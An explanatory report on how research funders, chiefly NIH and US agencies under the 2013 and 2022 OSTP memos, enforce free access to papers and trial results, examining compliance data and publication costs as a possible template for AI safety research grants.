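# Open-access mandates in public research funding as a template for AI safety

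## What a research funder can require, and how

Under an open-access mandate, a research funder makes free access to the resulting papers a condition of its funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's funder of medical research, has had a mandate in force since 2008, and other public funders in the United States and Europe have their own. The usual argument is that taxpayers have already paid for the work, which journals have traditionally sold to readers by subscription. *Federal Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, puts federal spending on research and development at an estimated $195.7 billion in fiscal year 2024. Some funders also require the data behind a paper, or the results of a project that produced no paper. Governments now also fund research on the safety of artificial intelligence, and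 the record of the older rules is evidence about what governments could require in return.

### How a grant condition binds

Lauer (2018), in *Wait…It's Not MY Grant?*, reminded researchers that NIH mostly makes awards to institutions rather than people. The grantee, usually a university or hospital, names a principal investigator to lead the project. Under NIH's *Definition of Terms*, this scientist answers to the institution's officials for the proper conduct of the work, including all required reports. A separate official with authority to sign for the institution takes on the legal obligations.

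The duty to share a paper is one of the terms of the award, alongside rules on animal welfare, lobbying and accounting. NIH sends the university a Notice of Award, a legally binding document that contains the terms or refers to them. The main one is the Grants Policy Statement, a compilation of NIH policies that NIH (2026) last reissued in March 2026. Policy changes that NIH announces later also become terms. The university does not sign a separate contract about papers. Under NIH's *Overview of Terms and Conditions*, it agrees to all the terms when it draws money from the federal payment system. If a term would stop it from accepting the award, it has to raise the matter before drawing the money.

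eCFR's *Remedies for noncompliance*, the online text of the US regulation on breaches of federal awards, sets out what an agency can do when a grantee breaks a term. It may first attach specific conditions to the award. If it decides that these cannot cure the breach, it may hold back payments until the grantee corrects the fault, refuse to cover the costs of the activity concerned, suspend or end the award, start proceedings to bar the grantee from federal funding, or refuse further money for the project. All of these are powers that the agency may use or leave unused.

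Nearly all open-access mandates work through money, so a funder has the most leverage while it still has some to pay out. Papers often appear after an award has ended, as *The National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy* (2024) acknowledges, and by then the funder can withhold only the university's future grants. NIH therefore reserves the right to consider a breach in later funding decisions about the whole institution. One scientist's missing paper can in principle count against colleagues who had no part in it, which gives the university a reason to press the scientist to comply.

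A law binds people whether or not they take the government's money. A 2007 US statute, spelled out in a later regulation, requires those responsible for certain clinical trials (experiments that test treatments on people) to register them and report their results in a public database, ClinicalTrials.gov. The statute applies even to a drug company that pays for its own trial and so has no grant terms to break. Civil penalties were up to $10,000 a day before later adjustments, according to a summary table distributed by Columbia University. NIH has a parallel policy that rests on its grant terms, and the main threat is loss of funding. That policy binds only those who take NIH money, but according to NIH's *Policy and Regulation on ClinicalTrials.gov Registration and Reporting* it covers every trial NIH funds, including those that the regulation leaves out.

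### From manuscript to published paper

Funders' rules apply to particular versions of a paper. Researchers write a manuscript and submit it to a journal. An editor checks that it suits the journal and sends it for peer review by other experts in the field, who recommend rejection, revision or acceptance. Peer review can take several rounds, and GAO describes acceptance with no revisions as very rare. The accepted manuscript is the author's final version, which includes every change the reviewers prompted but not the journal's copy-editing and typesetting. The journal then publishes its edited version, which publishers call the version of record. NIH claims rights over the accepted manuscript but not over the version of record.

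Authors can also put a manuscript online themselves, as a preprint. *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a preprint server runs only basic checks, such as for plagiarism or offensive content, and typically posts a submission within a few days. Authors may post before they submit to a journal, during peer review, or without submitting to a journal at all. In physics, mathematics and computing, the usual server is arXiv.

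An accepted paper can be made free to read by two main routes. In the first, which librarians call "green", the author deposits the accepted manuscript in a repository, an online archive that the funder accepts. NIH's repository is PubMed Central, which takes manuscripts without a fee. Some funders allow an embargo, a delay between the journal's publication and the free copy. US agencies could allow up to 12 months until the White House told them in a 2022 memo to end the delay.

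The second route is for the journal itself to make the paper free to read. Under the "gold" model, the author pays a publication charge, also called an article processing charge, to publish in a journal that anyone can read. A "hybrid" journal sells subscriptions but will make an individual paper free to read for a charge. In "diamond" journals, the publisher or an outside sponsor pays instead of the author. GAO distinguishes "public access", which means that publicly funded work is free for anyone to read, usually through a repository, from "open access", which means the publishing arrangements that make a paper free, often with a licence to reuse it. The difference affects budgets because depositing a paper costs the author nothing, while a publication charge usually comes out of money that could have paid for research.

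### Two kinds of duty

Most open-access mandates impose a free-access duty, meaning that any paper the grantee publishes must be free to read. The current NIH rule imposes this duty on manuscripts that a journal accepts on or after 1 July 2025. *Public Access Policy Details* gives this start date, which is earlier than the one NIH first announced. A results-reporting duty requires the grantee to disclose the results whether or not anyone writes a paper. The standard example is NIH's clinical trial policy, under which NIH expects summary results within 365 days of the primary completion date, roughly the day the team takes its last measurement of the trial's main outcome (Lauer 2023, *NIH Clinical Trials Reporting Compliance*).

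Suppose a team tests a drug with NIH money, the drug does not work, and the scientists never write up the trial. They have met the free-access duty, because there is no accepted manuscript to deposit, but they breach the results-reporting duty once the 365 days run out.

Null results are hard to publish, and Zhou and colleagues note that editors and reviewers tend not to favour them. Under an open-access mandate, authors and journals still decide which findings to publish, and the mandate affects only who can read them afterwards.

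A funder may require grantees to share the data behind a published paper, or the data from the whole project. Many funders ask for a data management plan, in which the grantee says what data it will keep and share, where, when and with what limits.

### The parts of a disclosure rule

A rule of either kind has to specify whom it binds, what they must disclose, by when, where, with what exceptions, who checks, and what happens if someone breaks it. The table describes two NIH rules in these terms, the public access policy for papers and the clinical trial policy. The description of the clinical trial policy draws on NIH's grant terms and Columbia University's summary table.

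| Part of the rule | NIH public access policy | NIH clinical trial policy |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Holders of NIH grants, contracts and other awards; NIH's own staff | Institutions and investigators that run trials with NIH money |
| What they must disclose | The accepted manuscript of any journal paper that NIH funded in whole or in part | Registration details and summary results |
| By when | Deposit on acceptance; free to read on the day the journal publishes | Results within 365 days of the primary completion date |
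| Where | PubMed Central | ClinicalTrials.gov |
| Exceptions | None for small awards or for papers with other funders | Trials that use only NIH-supported infrastructure; NIH has put off enforcement for some basic studies with human participants |
| Who checks | NIH | NIH; the institution's signing official also certifies compliance |
| What happens on breach | Delay to the next year's funding; possible effect on later funding decisions | Possible suspension or end of funding; possible effect on later decisions; a public mark on the trial's record |

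Every deadline runs from some event, and the choice of event determines what kind of duty the rule imposes. In the first column, the deadline runs from the date a journal accepts a manuscript, so authors can avoid the duty by never submitting one. In the second, it runs from the end of measurement, which every completed trial reaches, whatever it found.

Missing trial results are easier to detect than papers that were never written. The trial policy requires registration, so an outsider can look up a trial that ended two years ago and see that its results are missing. PubMed Central has no comparable record of unwritten papers. NIH can instead look for published papers that lack a free copy there, and it makes this easier by requiring authors to acknowledge its funding in the text.

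### Three measures of success

People who say that a disclosure rule has worked may mean different things. The easiest measure is how many agencies have adopted rules. GAO reviewed nine US agencies after the 2022 memo and found that seven had issued updated plans or policies, while the Department of Transportation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were still drafting theirs. This count doesn't show whether any researchers changed what they did.

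The compliance rate is the share of outputs covered by a rule that meet it. It means little unless readers know which outputs were counted and when. Heidt's *NIH Fails to Enforce Rules for Reporting Clinical Trial Results* describes a federal inspector's review, which found that about half of the NIH-funded trials examined for 2019 and 2020 had reported their results properly. Counting late reports as compliant would presumably raise the figure for the same trials.

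A rule's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the rule. It is the hardest of the three to measure because analysts can't observe what would have happened and have to estimate it, for instance from similar papers that the rule did not cover or from the trend before it began. A rule can have high adoption and compliance but a counterfactual effect near zero if researchers would have shared the same papers anyway, which is a real possibility in machine learning.

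### AI safety research and the preprint habit

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes methods for training systems to do what their developers intend, and tests for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computers. Governments fund some of this work through grants to universities, non-profit groups and companies, as the United Kingdom does through its Alignment Project. Some governments also run research institutes. A project may produce code, datasets or test results, with or without a paper. AI companies also do a good deal of safety research at their own expense, and grant conditions do not apply to that work.

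Much AI safety research is machine learning, and most machine-learning papers are already free to read. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) found that about 80 per cent of papers from three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, were on arXiv, ranging from 79.4 per cent (NeurIPS 2023) to 84.2 per cent (ICML 2023 and ICLR 2024). If anything, these figures understate free access, because all three conferences put their accepted papers online at no charge. However, the figures cover machine learning as a whole, and safety papers could differ.

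Ritzert's count does not show when the authors posted, but interviews give some evidence. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 15 academics, most of them in AI, and nine called preprinting a norm of their community. Many said they used to wait for acceptance and now post earlier. The sample is small, and two of the 15 had never posted a preprint. *TopVenues* (2026) covers a larger sample in computer security, a neighbouring field. It matched papers from four leading conferences in 2024 and 2025 to their preprints, and only a few of those preprints dated from after the start of the conference month.

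Preprints also make public work that no journal or conference has accepted. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 77 per cent of computer science preprints on arXiv eventually reach a peer-reviewed venue. The rest, nearly a quarter, are free to read even though no open-access mandate would have covered them.

A requirement to make machine-learning papers free to read would therefore probably start with high compliance and change little. If it copied the NIH rule word for word, it might not even apply to many of those papers. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and the NIH rule covers only manuscripts accepted by a journal. NIH defines a journal as a periodical that is in the National Library of Medicine's journal catalogue or meets criteria such as eligibility for a serial number. Only some conference proceedings would meet that definition.

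## How NIH came to enforce free access to papers

In 2005, NIH asked the researchers it funded to submit their papers to a free repository. It made this a requirement in 2008, and in 2013 it began withholding money when papers were missing. The repository and the submission process stayed much the same throughout, so changes in how researchers behaved are fairly good evidence of the effect of each kind of pressure.

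### A request without a penalty

In September 2004 NIH proposed that researchers deposit their accepted manuscripts in PubMed Central, which would make each one free within six months of publication. NIH (2009) reported that two-thirds of comments favoured that limit, but the agency settled on 12 months out of deference to some publishers. The policy, which took effect in May 2005, encouraged deposit but did not require it.

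By the end of 2005, researchers had deposited only 1,636 of the about 43,000 manuscripts that the policy covered, or 3.8 per cent. These figures come from the agency's first progress report, as summarised in *NIH report to Congress* (2006), a post on the blog Open Access News.

The National Library of Medicine (NLM) is the part of NIH that runs PubMed Central. Its advisory board, the NLM Board of Regents (2006), doubted that researchers did not deposit papers mainly because they hadn't heard of the policy or found the system too awkward. Most NIH-funded researchers seemed to know about the policy, and the submission system was relatively easy to use. NIH later found that a deposit took about ten minutes. Worry about upsetting journals may explain some of the reluctance. But 60 per cent of the authors who did deposit allowed immediate release, and only 23 per cent asked for a delay of ten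 months or more, though these authors were volunteers and probably the keenest.

The most likely reason researchers ignored the request is that depositing a paper did little for them and they faced no penalty for not doing it. The board told NIH's director that the policy could not achieve its goals unless deposit became mandatory.

### The 2008 statute

A spending law signed in December 2007 directed NIH to require every investigator it funded to submit manuscripts to PubMed Central when a journal accepted them, for public release no later than 12 months after publication. NIH applied the rule to papers accepted from 7 April 2008 and wrote it into the terms of its awards. A 2009 spending law made the requirement permanent.

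The statute covered only manuscripts. Some commenters in 2008 wanted NIH to extend the new policy to data and unpublished results, but NIH replied that Congress had been very specific about what grantees must submit. As a result, NIH's largest disclosure rule required grantees to make their papers free to read but not to report results they hadn't published.

Copyright was the main legal difficulty. Authors usually own their manuscripts at first and then sign the rights over to the journal, which could in principle forbid them to deposit the manuscript in PubMed Central. NIH left it to authors and their universities to prevent this, and suggested a sentence they could add to the publishing agreement in which the journal acknowledged the author's right to make the deposit. If a journal refused, the author might have to publish elsewhere. NIH said in 2009 that it knew of no case in which a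 publisher had stopped an author from complying.

Many publishers helped authors comply, either by sending manuscripts to NIH on their behalf or by supplying the finished articles directly. When the journalist Richard Poynder asked NIH why publishers did this, the agency said they wanted to be visible on PubMed Central, to offer authors a service, and to control which version went online. In a comment on Poynder's post, *Open Access Mandates* (2012), an Elsevier director estimated that more than 60 per cent of the manuscripts on PubMed Central came from journals whose publishers deposit for authors. If she was right, much of the rise in compliance after 2008 needed little effort from researchers. To get the same result, a funder in a field without such publishers would have to rely on authors alone.

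### What the compliance rates count

NIH's *Plan for Increasing Access to Scientific Publications and Digital Scientific Data* (2015) gives the best-documented figure, which is based on papers published over more than five years. The table shows it alongside the earlier rates.

| Papers covered | Rate | What the rate counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to December 2005 | 3.8% | Manuscripts deposited under the voluntary policy, out of about 43,000 papers | Open Access News |
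| May 2005 to December 2007 | 19% | Papers NIH collected from all sources, out of an estimated 80,000 a year | NIH |
| April to August 2008 | 56% | Estimated papers submitted each month, out of the same yearly target | NIH |
| End of 2008; end of 2009; 2012 | 49%; 70%; 75% | Compliance with the mandatory policy; the post gives no denominator | Poynder |
| July 2008 to October 2013 | 83% | 424,000 papers on PubMed Central by 2 May 2014, out of about 512,000 | NIH |

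These figures can't be read as a single trend. The 56 per cent for the first months of the mandate is higher than the 49 per cent for the end of the same year, probably because the two rates measure different things. The 3.8 and 19 per cent figures cover overlapping periods, but only the 19 per cent figure includes papers from all sources. Even so, deposits clearly jumped as soon as the law required them, then rose more slowly, and about a quarter of the papers were still missing by 2012.

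The true compliance rate was probably a little lower than 83 per cent. NIH calculated the figure from every paper that someone had linked to one of its awards, using authors' entries in its submission system and bibliography tool, progress reports, and the acknowledgements printed in the papers. This left out any paper whose authors neither reported it nor thanked NIH. NIH also counted a paper as compliant once it was on PubMed Central, however late it arrived, so the figure does not show how many papers met the deadline.

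NIH put the cost of running the policy at $4.0 million to $4.5 million a year, which works out to less than $50 for each paper it covered.

### Holding the next payment

Until 2013 NIH mostly relied on persuasion. From May 2008 it told researchers to give a PubMed Central reference number whenever they cited one of their NIH-funded papers in an application or report. If a paper was missing, the institute that managed the grant wrote to the investigator. In theory, NIH could have used the stronger powers it holds over any award. When Poynder asked how often it had done so, the agency said it did not collect statistics on its compliance efforts.

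In November 2012 NIH announced a simpler penalty, which was to delay the next year's money for any grant with a missing paper. It later set the start date at 1 July 2013. The penalty works because of how NIH pays. NC State University's *NIH Public Access Policy* explains that NIH releases the money for a multi-year grant one year at a time. Each later instalment depends on a progress report and is called a non-competing continuation award, because the project has already won its competition.

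NIH's *Upcoming Changes to Public Access Policy Reporting Requirements* (2012) describes the check, which runs as follows:

1. PubMed Central processes a paper and gives it a reference number, the PMCID. An interim number from the submission system can stand in while the paper is on its way.
2. The principal investigator uses My NCBI, NIH's online bibliography tool, to link each paper to the award that paid for it. This includes papers that other people wrote with the award's money. The tool shows whether each paper complies.
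3. The electronic progress report imports the list from My NCBI, and the investigator ticks the papers that belong in that year's report.
4. If any of them does not comply, the system sends an automatic email that asks for a reply by a date two weeks before the next budget year begins.
5. NIH holds the award until the grantee sends evidence that the paper now complies, or a satisfactory explanation. NIH's example of a good explanation is that the sole author died before finishing the deposit.

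An investigator could try to avoid enforcement by leaving a noncompliant paper off the report. But NIH requires grantees to list every paper from the award, whether or not it complies, and to certify that the list is complete. Investigators also have a selfish reason to list every paper, because papers are the main proof that a project has been productive, and NIH's systems credit an award only with those listed in the right part of the report.

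Delaying a payment is a mild penalty compared with NIH's other powers, such as ending an award. The grantee loses no money if it fixes the problem, which may take ten minutes. This mildness probably makes the threat more believable, because an agency will hesitate to end a cancer project over a missing manuscript but can delay a payment routinely. Sending an automatic email also spares its staff an awkward decision about whom to pursue.

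### What deposits did next

Researchers began to respond before NIH had held any payments under the new rule. *NIH Sees Surge in Open-Access Manuscripts* (Price, 2013), citing *Nature*'s news blog, reported that authors approved more than 10,000 manuscripts for PubMed Central in May 2013, compared with a monthly average of 5,100 in 2011–12.

The surge is good evidence that the threat got people's attention, but it doesn't mean that compliance doubled. NIH's count of 512,000 papers implies that its grantees were publishing about 8,000 a month, so some of the 10,000 manuscripts must have been older papers that authors deposited late. The figure also leaves out finished articles that publishers sent in themselves. And one month's deposits can't show how far the compliance rate rose or whether it stayed up.

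Holds were common once they began. Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don’t comply with open-access policy* (April 2014) reported that NIH was not tracking how many grants it had held, but University of Maryland's *NIH Public Access Compliance* cites an NIH figure, from around that time or later, that missing papers had delayed about a fifth of continuation awards. Maryland's own review found that its compliance was improving but many of its awards were still on hold.

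Universities had good reason to help, since a hold interrupts their income as well as the scientist's. In January 2013 NIH gave them a tool that tracks compliance across a whole institution. Thibodeau, Mazure and colleagues report in *Piecing Together Public Access Compliance Issues* that compliance at Duke University's medical centre rose from 75 per cent in 2013 to 97 per cent in 2016, while librarians there advised researchers on journal policies and searched for missing papers. Duke may not be typical, because universities with a dedicated library team probably do better than most.

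NIH improved its tools and introduced the penalty at nearly the same time, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. The penalty looks more important, though. Researchers had been able to deposit papers online since 2005, and NIH had made the system easier to use in 2008, but the deposit rate was levelling off at around 75 per cent before the agency put funding at risk. The new tools showed universities which papers were missing, which they needed to know before they could respond to the threat.

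### Other funders, with and without penalties

In 2018 Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto published a study in *Nature* of 12 funders in Europe and North America with open-access mandates. The Publication Plan's *Do authors comply with funder-mandated open access policies?* (2018) reports that the pair identified about 1.3 million papers and found that two-thirds were free to read. About half of the free papers were available both in a repository and on the journal's website. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory adds that compliance was rising over time, and that the two researchers warned of idiosyncrasies in their data.

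NIH probably stood well above that average. Its 83 per cent includes only papers on PubMed Central, while Larivière and Sugimoto also counted free copies on journals' websites. For the same set of papers, their broader test would have given NIH an equal or higher rate.

Differences in compliance between funders are weak evidence that enforcement and a good repository raise compliance, because the funders also support different fields. Biomedical researchers have had a central archive since 2000 and publishers who deposit papers in it for them. A funder of history or economics could copy NIH's penalties and still get a lower compliance rate.

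The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, is a closer comparison. It began requiring free access in 2006, two years before NIH, and it paid its researchers' publication charges. Its compliance rate in early 2012 was only 55 per cent, against 75 per cent at NIH. Poynder suggested that NIH had more authority because of its size, that it had done more to ensure compliance, and that its longer embargo made publishers more willing to help. One of his readers, the open-access advocate Cameron Neylon, thought the main reason was that NIH had tied deposit to grant reporting. Any of these explanations could be right, but the comparison suggests that paying researchers' costs was not enough to secure compliance.

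Wellcome then began to withhold money as well. It held back 63 grant payments over about a year, and Physics Today reported that compliance with its policy rose as a result. A change within one funder is better evidence than a difference between two, because the field and the repository stay the same. Researchers responded at both medical funders after each added a financial penalty to a rule that was already several years old. This is fairly strong evidence that enforcement matters, at least in medicine, but it doesn't show how much a repository contributes, since both funders already had one.

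These rates don't measure how much difference the mandate made, but NIH's voluntary period offers a rough baseline. Before the mandate, the agency could collect only 19 per cent of its papers from any source. Afterwards it collected most of them. The mandate and its enforcement must have greatly increased the number of papers on PubMed Central. Their effect on free access overall was smaller, because authors had posted some of those papers elsewhere or would have published them in free journals anyway.

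### The end of the embargo

For two decades, NIH kept the 12-month delay it had conceded to publishers. The delay seems to have protected journals, which some people had feared free copies would drive out of business. NIH found that the number of medical and health journals grew by 21 per cent between 2007 and 2012, and that average prices for health science journals rose by 24 per cent between 2007 and 2013. Two studies of downloads from publishers' sites had conflicting results. One, of 14 journals, found fewer downloads when PubMed Central also carried the finished article. The other randomly assigned papers from 135 journals and found more downloads when a repository also held the accepted manuscript.

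This evidence doesn't settle what happens without an embargo. A library that wants this year's research has much less reason to subscribe when the free copy is available the same day than when it comes a year later.

Following the 2022 White House memo, NIH issued a policy in December 2024 that ended the delay before papers became free to read. The policy took effect on 1 July 2025 (NIH, 2025). The statute already required authors to submit manuscripts on acceptance, so the practical change for readers is that they no longer have to wait a year. *Simulating potential APC caps on NIH-funded articles*, a 2026 engineering education paper, counted more than 113,000 journal articles that acknowledged NIH in 2025, though journals had accepted some of these before the policy took effect.

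The new policy also has a stronger legal basis than the 2008 policy, under which NIH told authors to negotiate with publishers for permission. Federal grant regulations let a university or its researchers hold the copyright in work that a grant pays for, but they reserve a licence for the government to copy, publish and use the work for federal purposes without paying, and to let others do the same. NIH relies on this licence to post accepted manuscripts. The government gets the licence when it makes the award, before any journal has seen the paper, so an author who later signs the copyright over to a publisher passes it on with the licence attached. The licence does not in itself give every reader the right to republish or adapt a paper, so the policy provides public access without all the freedoms that open-access advocates want.

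### Who pays for immediate access

NIH believes authors can meet the requirement for free, but almost all the commercial publishers that GAO interviewed said they would now offer federally funded researchers only options that carry a publication charge. They argued that the embargo had protected their subscription income and that no one would pay to read what a repository gives away on the same day. *Nature*'s website directs authors to its paid route if they must provide immediate access. Among the 100 journals that publish the most federally funded research, the average charge in 2024 was about $3,025 in gold journals and $4,072 in hybrid ones.

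An NIH official told GAO that authors could look for publishers that permit free deposit, but GAO was sceptical. It concluded that there was currently no practical way to deposit a peer-reviewed paper without paying, because researchers need peer review and publishers organise it. That is too strong as a general claim, because GAO itself found two exceptions. One commercial publisher still let authors publish in its subscription journals and deposit at once, though it expected to stop if larger rivals did the same. A non-profit publisher also allowed free deposit, and believed that libraries would keep subscribing anyway. GAO may well be right, however, about authors who want to publish in a particular prestigious journal.

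According to R&D World, NIH guidance bars grantees from using NIH money to pay a fee that a journal charges only because a manuscript falls under the public access policy. Using grant money for a fee aimed openly at NIH authors would clearly break this rule. The ordinary open-access charge at a hybrid journal is harder to classify, because any author can choose to pay it but an NIH author may have no other way to publish there.

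In July 2025 NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, went further and announced a cap on the publication costs that grants can cover, to start in the 2026 fiscal year. NIH complained that some major publishers charge as much as $13,000 for a single article while also collecting large subscription fees from government agencies. It then asked for comments on five options, which GAO lists:

- pay no publication costs at all;
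- pay up to a fixed sum for each paper, such as $2,000;
- set a fixed sum but allow more, such as $3,000, when the journal pays its peer reviewers;
- limit publication costs to a share of the award, such as 0.8 per cent;
- limit both the sum for each paper and the share of the award.

A $2,000 cap would fall well short of the average charges above, so the author would have to find the difference or choose a cheaper journal. A limit of 0.8 per cent would give a $500,000 award $4,000 for all its papers, slightly less than the average charge for one paper in a hybrid journal. The team could spend the money on one paper or spread it over several in cheaper journals, but the limit would be hard on small projects that produce many papers. If NIH paid nothing, authors would still have to make their papers free and would depend on journals that let them do so without a fee.

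FABBS (2025), a federation of societies in the behavioural and brain sciences, raised three objections that apply to any cap on publication charges. Cheaper journals might raise their prices to the cap. Publishers might accept more papers to make up for lower charges, which could weaken peer review. If the expensive journals refused to cut their prices, only scientists with other sources of money could afford to publish in them. These are predictions, and the first two depend partly on how much journals compete for authors. The third seems the most likely under a low cap, because a few journals are prestigious enough to have little reason to lower their charges.

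By December 2025 NIH had received more than 900 comments, and an official told GAO that the agency aimed to develop a final policy in 2026. The White House proposed a broader restriction in its April 2026 budget request, which would bar the use of federal funds for "prohibitively high publishing costs" unless a statute requires them or an agency approves them in advance.

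## The 2022 White House memo and what agencies did with it

NIH dropped its 12-month embargo in response to guidance from the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House office that advises the president on science. The guidance covers every federal agency that funds research. It is the closest thing the United States has to a general open-access mandate, although OSTP must rely on agencies to write it into their grants.

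In February 2013, OSTP issued its first memo on public access, *Increasing Access to the Results of Federally Funded Scientific Research* (Holdren, 2013). Holdren directed each agency that spent more than $100 million a year on research and development to write a plan for public access to papers and data. He set a 12-month embargo as the guideline, the same delay that NIH allowed, and told agencies to pay for this from their existing budgets.

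The second memo, *Ensuring Free, Immediate, and Equitable Access to Federally Funded Research* (Nelson, 2022), states that all of those agencies had adopted policies by August 2022. But the policies were incomplete. In 2019 GAO reviewed 19 agencies and made 37 recommendations to 16 of them, and the agencies have since fully carried out 23.

### What changed in 2022

Alondra Nelson, who was then running OSTP, signed the second memo on 25 August 2022. It differs from the first as follows.

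| | 2013 memo | 2022 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies covered | Those spending over $100 million a year on research and development | All that fund research and development |
| Embargo | 12 months as a guideline, which agencies could vary by field | None |
| Data | Researchers write data management plans; agencies maximise free access | Data behind a peer-reviewed paper are free when the paper appears, with exceptions; agencies set timelines for other data |
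| Identifiers | Free publication details, such as authors and journal | Persistent identifiers for researchers, awards and outputs as well |
| Start | Each agency's own timeline | Policies in force by the end of 2025; up to two years longer for identifiers |

Most of the public argument has been about the embargo, but the data provision is also a large change. The 2013 memo required agencies to promote data sharing but set no date for it. In the 2022 memo, Nelson asked for the data behind a paper to be released when the paper is published. For data that never support a paper, she asked agencies only to develop "approaches and timelines" for sharing. Her definition of data also leaves out laboratory notebooks and preliminary analyses. Both memos call for free access, but neither told agencies to require a report of the results when a project produces no paper.

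A persistent identifier is a permanent code for a person, grant or document. Most journal papers have one, called a DOI. If every award had an identifier and every paper's record included the identifier of the award that funded it, a funder could list the papers from an award automatically instead of relying on authors to report them.

In arguing for an end to the delay, Nelson pointed mainly to the COVID-19 pandemic, when publishers voluntarily made research on the virus free immediately. GAO reports that more than 50 publishers and societies shared their papers through PubMed Central, but about two-thirds of those papers had temporary licences. Those licences expired in May 2023, and the papers they covered are no longer available there.

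### Exceptions and conference papers

The memo's specific exceptions apply to data. Agencies may recognise "legal, privacy, ethical, technical, intellectual property, or security limitations", and a footnote adds national security. Another says sharing should also protect confidential business information and avoid harming innovation and "U.S. competitiveness". Where full release is unsuitable, Nelson suggests limited access, for example through a secure data centre or an agreement with each user.

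These grounds are broad, and each agency decides how to apply them. A grantee with a commercial partner could plausibly invoke several at once. There is no comparable list for papers, only a general proviso that agencies should follow the law and consider matters such as privacy and national security. The 2013 memo covered only unclassified research, and the 2022 memo keeps any earlier provision it does not replace.

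The memo lets each agency decide whether its rule covers conference papers, the main form of publication in computer science. Peer-reviewed journal articles are always covered, but the memo says that scholarly publications "may include peer-reviewed book chapters, editorials, and peer-reviewed conference proceedings". An agency that limits its rule to journals, as NIH does, would comply with the memo but miss much of the AI research it funds.

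GAO notes that posting a preprint doesn't meet the guidance, because the guidance concerns peer-reviewed work. If an agency includes conference papers, a computer scientist whose paper is already on arXiv will still have to deposit the reviewed version in the agency's repository. This is extra work for the author that benefits most readers very little.

### Who makes grantees comply

Holdren wrote that OSTP "hereby directs" agencies to act, whereas Nelson wrote that it "recommends" that they do. Neither memo binds scientists or universities, and both state that they create no right enforceable against the government, so a reader can't sue over a missing paper.

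The 2013 memo required each agency's plan to contain a strategy for "measuring and, as necessary, enforcing compliance". The 2022 memo does not restate this requirement. It asks agencies to report to OSTP on request, and a committee of agency officials to recommend common measures and encourage compliance. The old requirement presumably still applies to the larger agencies, but it never applied to the smaller ones. OSTP's *Frequently Asked Questions 2022 Public Access Policy Guidance* (2022) confirms that agencies are responsible for their own compliance strategies.

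An agency could adopt a policy that follows the memo closely and still do nothing about missing papers. NIH had to threaten to delay funding to collect more of the papers it was missing, and OSTP doesn't tell other agencies in its guidance to do the same.

### GAO's audit of the agencies' rules

In May 2026 GAO published the most thorough check so far on what agencies had done. It chose six large funders and three small ones, and compared their documents with four parts of the guidance on papers:

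- how papers will become free to read;
- how people will be able to find and use them, including people who rely on screen readers;
- what readers may do with them;
- whether grants can cover reasonable publication costs.

Two analysts rated each document separately, then settled any differences. Seven of the nine agencies had an updated plan or policy. Five of the seven fully met the guidance, while the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Agriculture fell short on reuse rights.

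GAO accepted either a plan or a policy, but an NIH official told the auditors that a plan describes an agency's intentions, while a policy puts its requirements into effect. SPARC, a coalition of libraries that campaigns for open access, keeps a list of the policies. The table combines SPARC's list of 4 May 2026 with GAO's findings.

| Agency | Document, according to GAO | GAO's rating | Updated policy on papers, according to SPARC |
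|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Policy, December 2024 | Fully met | In effect July 2025 |
| Department of Energy | Policy, October 2024 | Fully met | In effect October 2024 |
| NASA | Plan, November 2024 | Fully met | Science directorate only, December 2022 |
| Department of Defense | Plan, December 2024 | Fully met | None |
| Social Security Administration | Plan, December 2023 | Fully met | None |
| NSF | Plan, February 2023 | Gap on reuse rights | In effect January 2026 |
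| Department of Agriculture | Plan, June 2023 | Gap on reuse rights | In effect April 2026 |
| Department of Transportation | Draft policy | Not rated | None |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None | Not rated | Not listed |

Of the five agencies that GAO gave full marks, only NIH and Energy had a formal policy to assess. Defense and Social Security received full marks for plans alone. NSF and Agriculture, the two agencies with gaps, have since put policies into effect. GAO assessed documents issued by August 2025, so its criticism of those two agencies may be out of date.

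The gap concerned what readers may do with a paper besides read it. NSF's plan said agencies would need to agree on a common licence but did not specify any rights or restrictions. The Agriculture Department's plan covered restrictions but not rights, because officials wanted to hear more from researchers and publishers first. GAO worried that people would hesitate to build on research if they did not know what the law allowed. None of the agencies it reviewed required authors to use a particular licence when publishing in journals.

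The Department of Transportation had expected to issue its policy by February 2026 but had not done so by April. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told GAO in early 2025 that its existing rules already did most of what OSTP wanted, but changed its position that August.

GAO's audit measured adoption and did not check whether grantees deposited their papers on time. It looked at the data provisions only to see whether grants could pay the costs. Its closest measure of compliance was that 87 per cent of the roughly 1.1 million papers with NIH funding from 2015 to 2024 were publicly accessible, which does not show how many reached PubMed Central by the deadline. Across all nine agencies, about 39 per cent of papers from 2024 were available only by subscription, but the older rules still allowed many of these authors a year's delay.

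The change will also reach readers slowly. SPARC lists 20 agencies with updated policies in effect, and ten of those policies, including NSF's, apply only to new awards. A team that won an NSF grant in 2025 can keep publishing under the old terms until the grant ends, and perhaps for some time afterwards.

GAO also looked for benefits and found that publicly accessible papers with NIH funding received 37 per cent more citations than paywalled ones, after adjusting for field, year and type of paper. The comparison can't show that free access caused the difference, because authors may be more willing to pay for open access when they think a paper is important.

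### What GAO expects publication charges to cost

GAO's most disputed finding is its forecast of what agencies will spend on publication charges. GAO first used SciVal, a database owned by the publisher Elsevier, to identify the papers that the nine agencies funded in 2024. Gold journals published 30 per cent of these papers, and hybrid journals published another 16 per cent for a charge. GAO multiplied the number of papers in each group by the average charge, $3,025 for gold journals and $4,072 for hybrid journals, and estimated that the agencies had spent about $295 million.

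GAO then estimated what the total would have been if every other paper had also carried a charge. It would have been about $607 million if those papers had all gone to gold journals, and about $715 million if they had all gone to hybrid ones. GAO's figures imply about 190,000 papers, of which some 102,000 appeared without a charge. Charging for these would have added about $310 million at the gold rate of $3,025 each, or about $416 million at the hybrid rate of $4,072.

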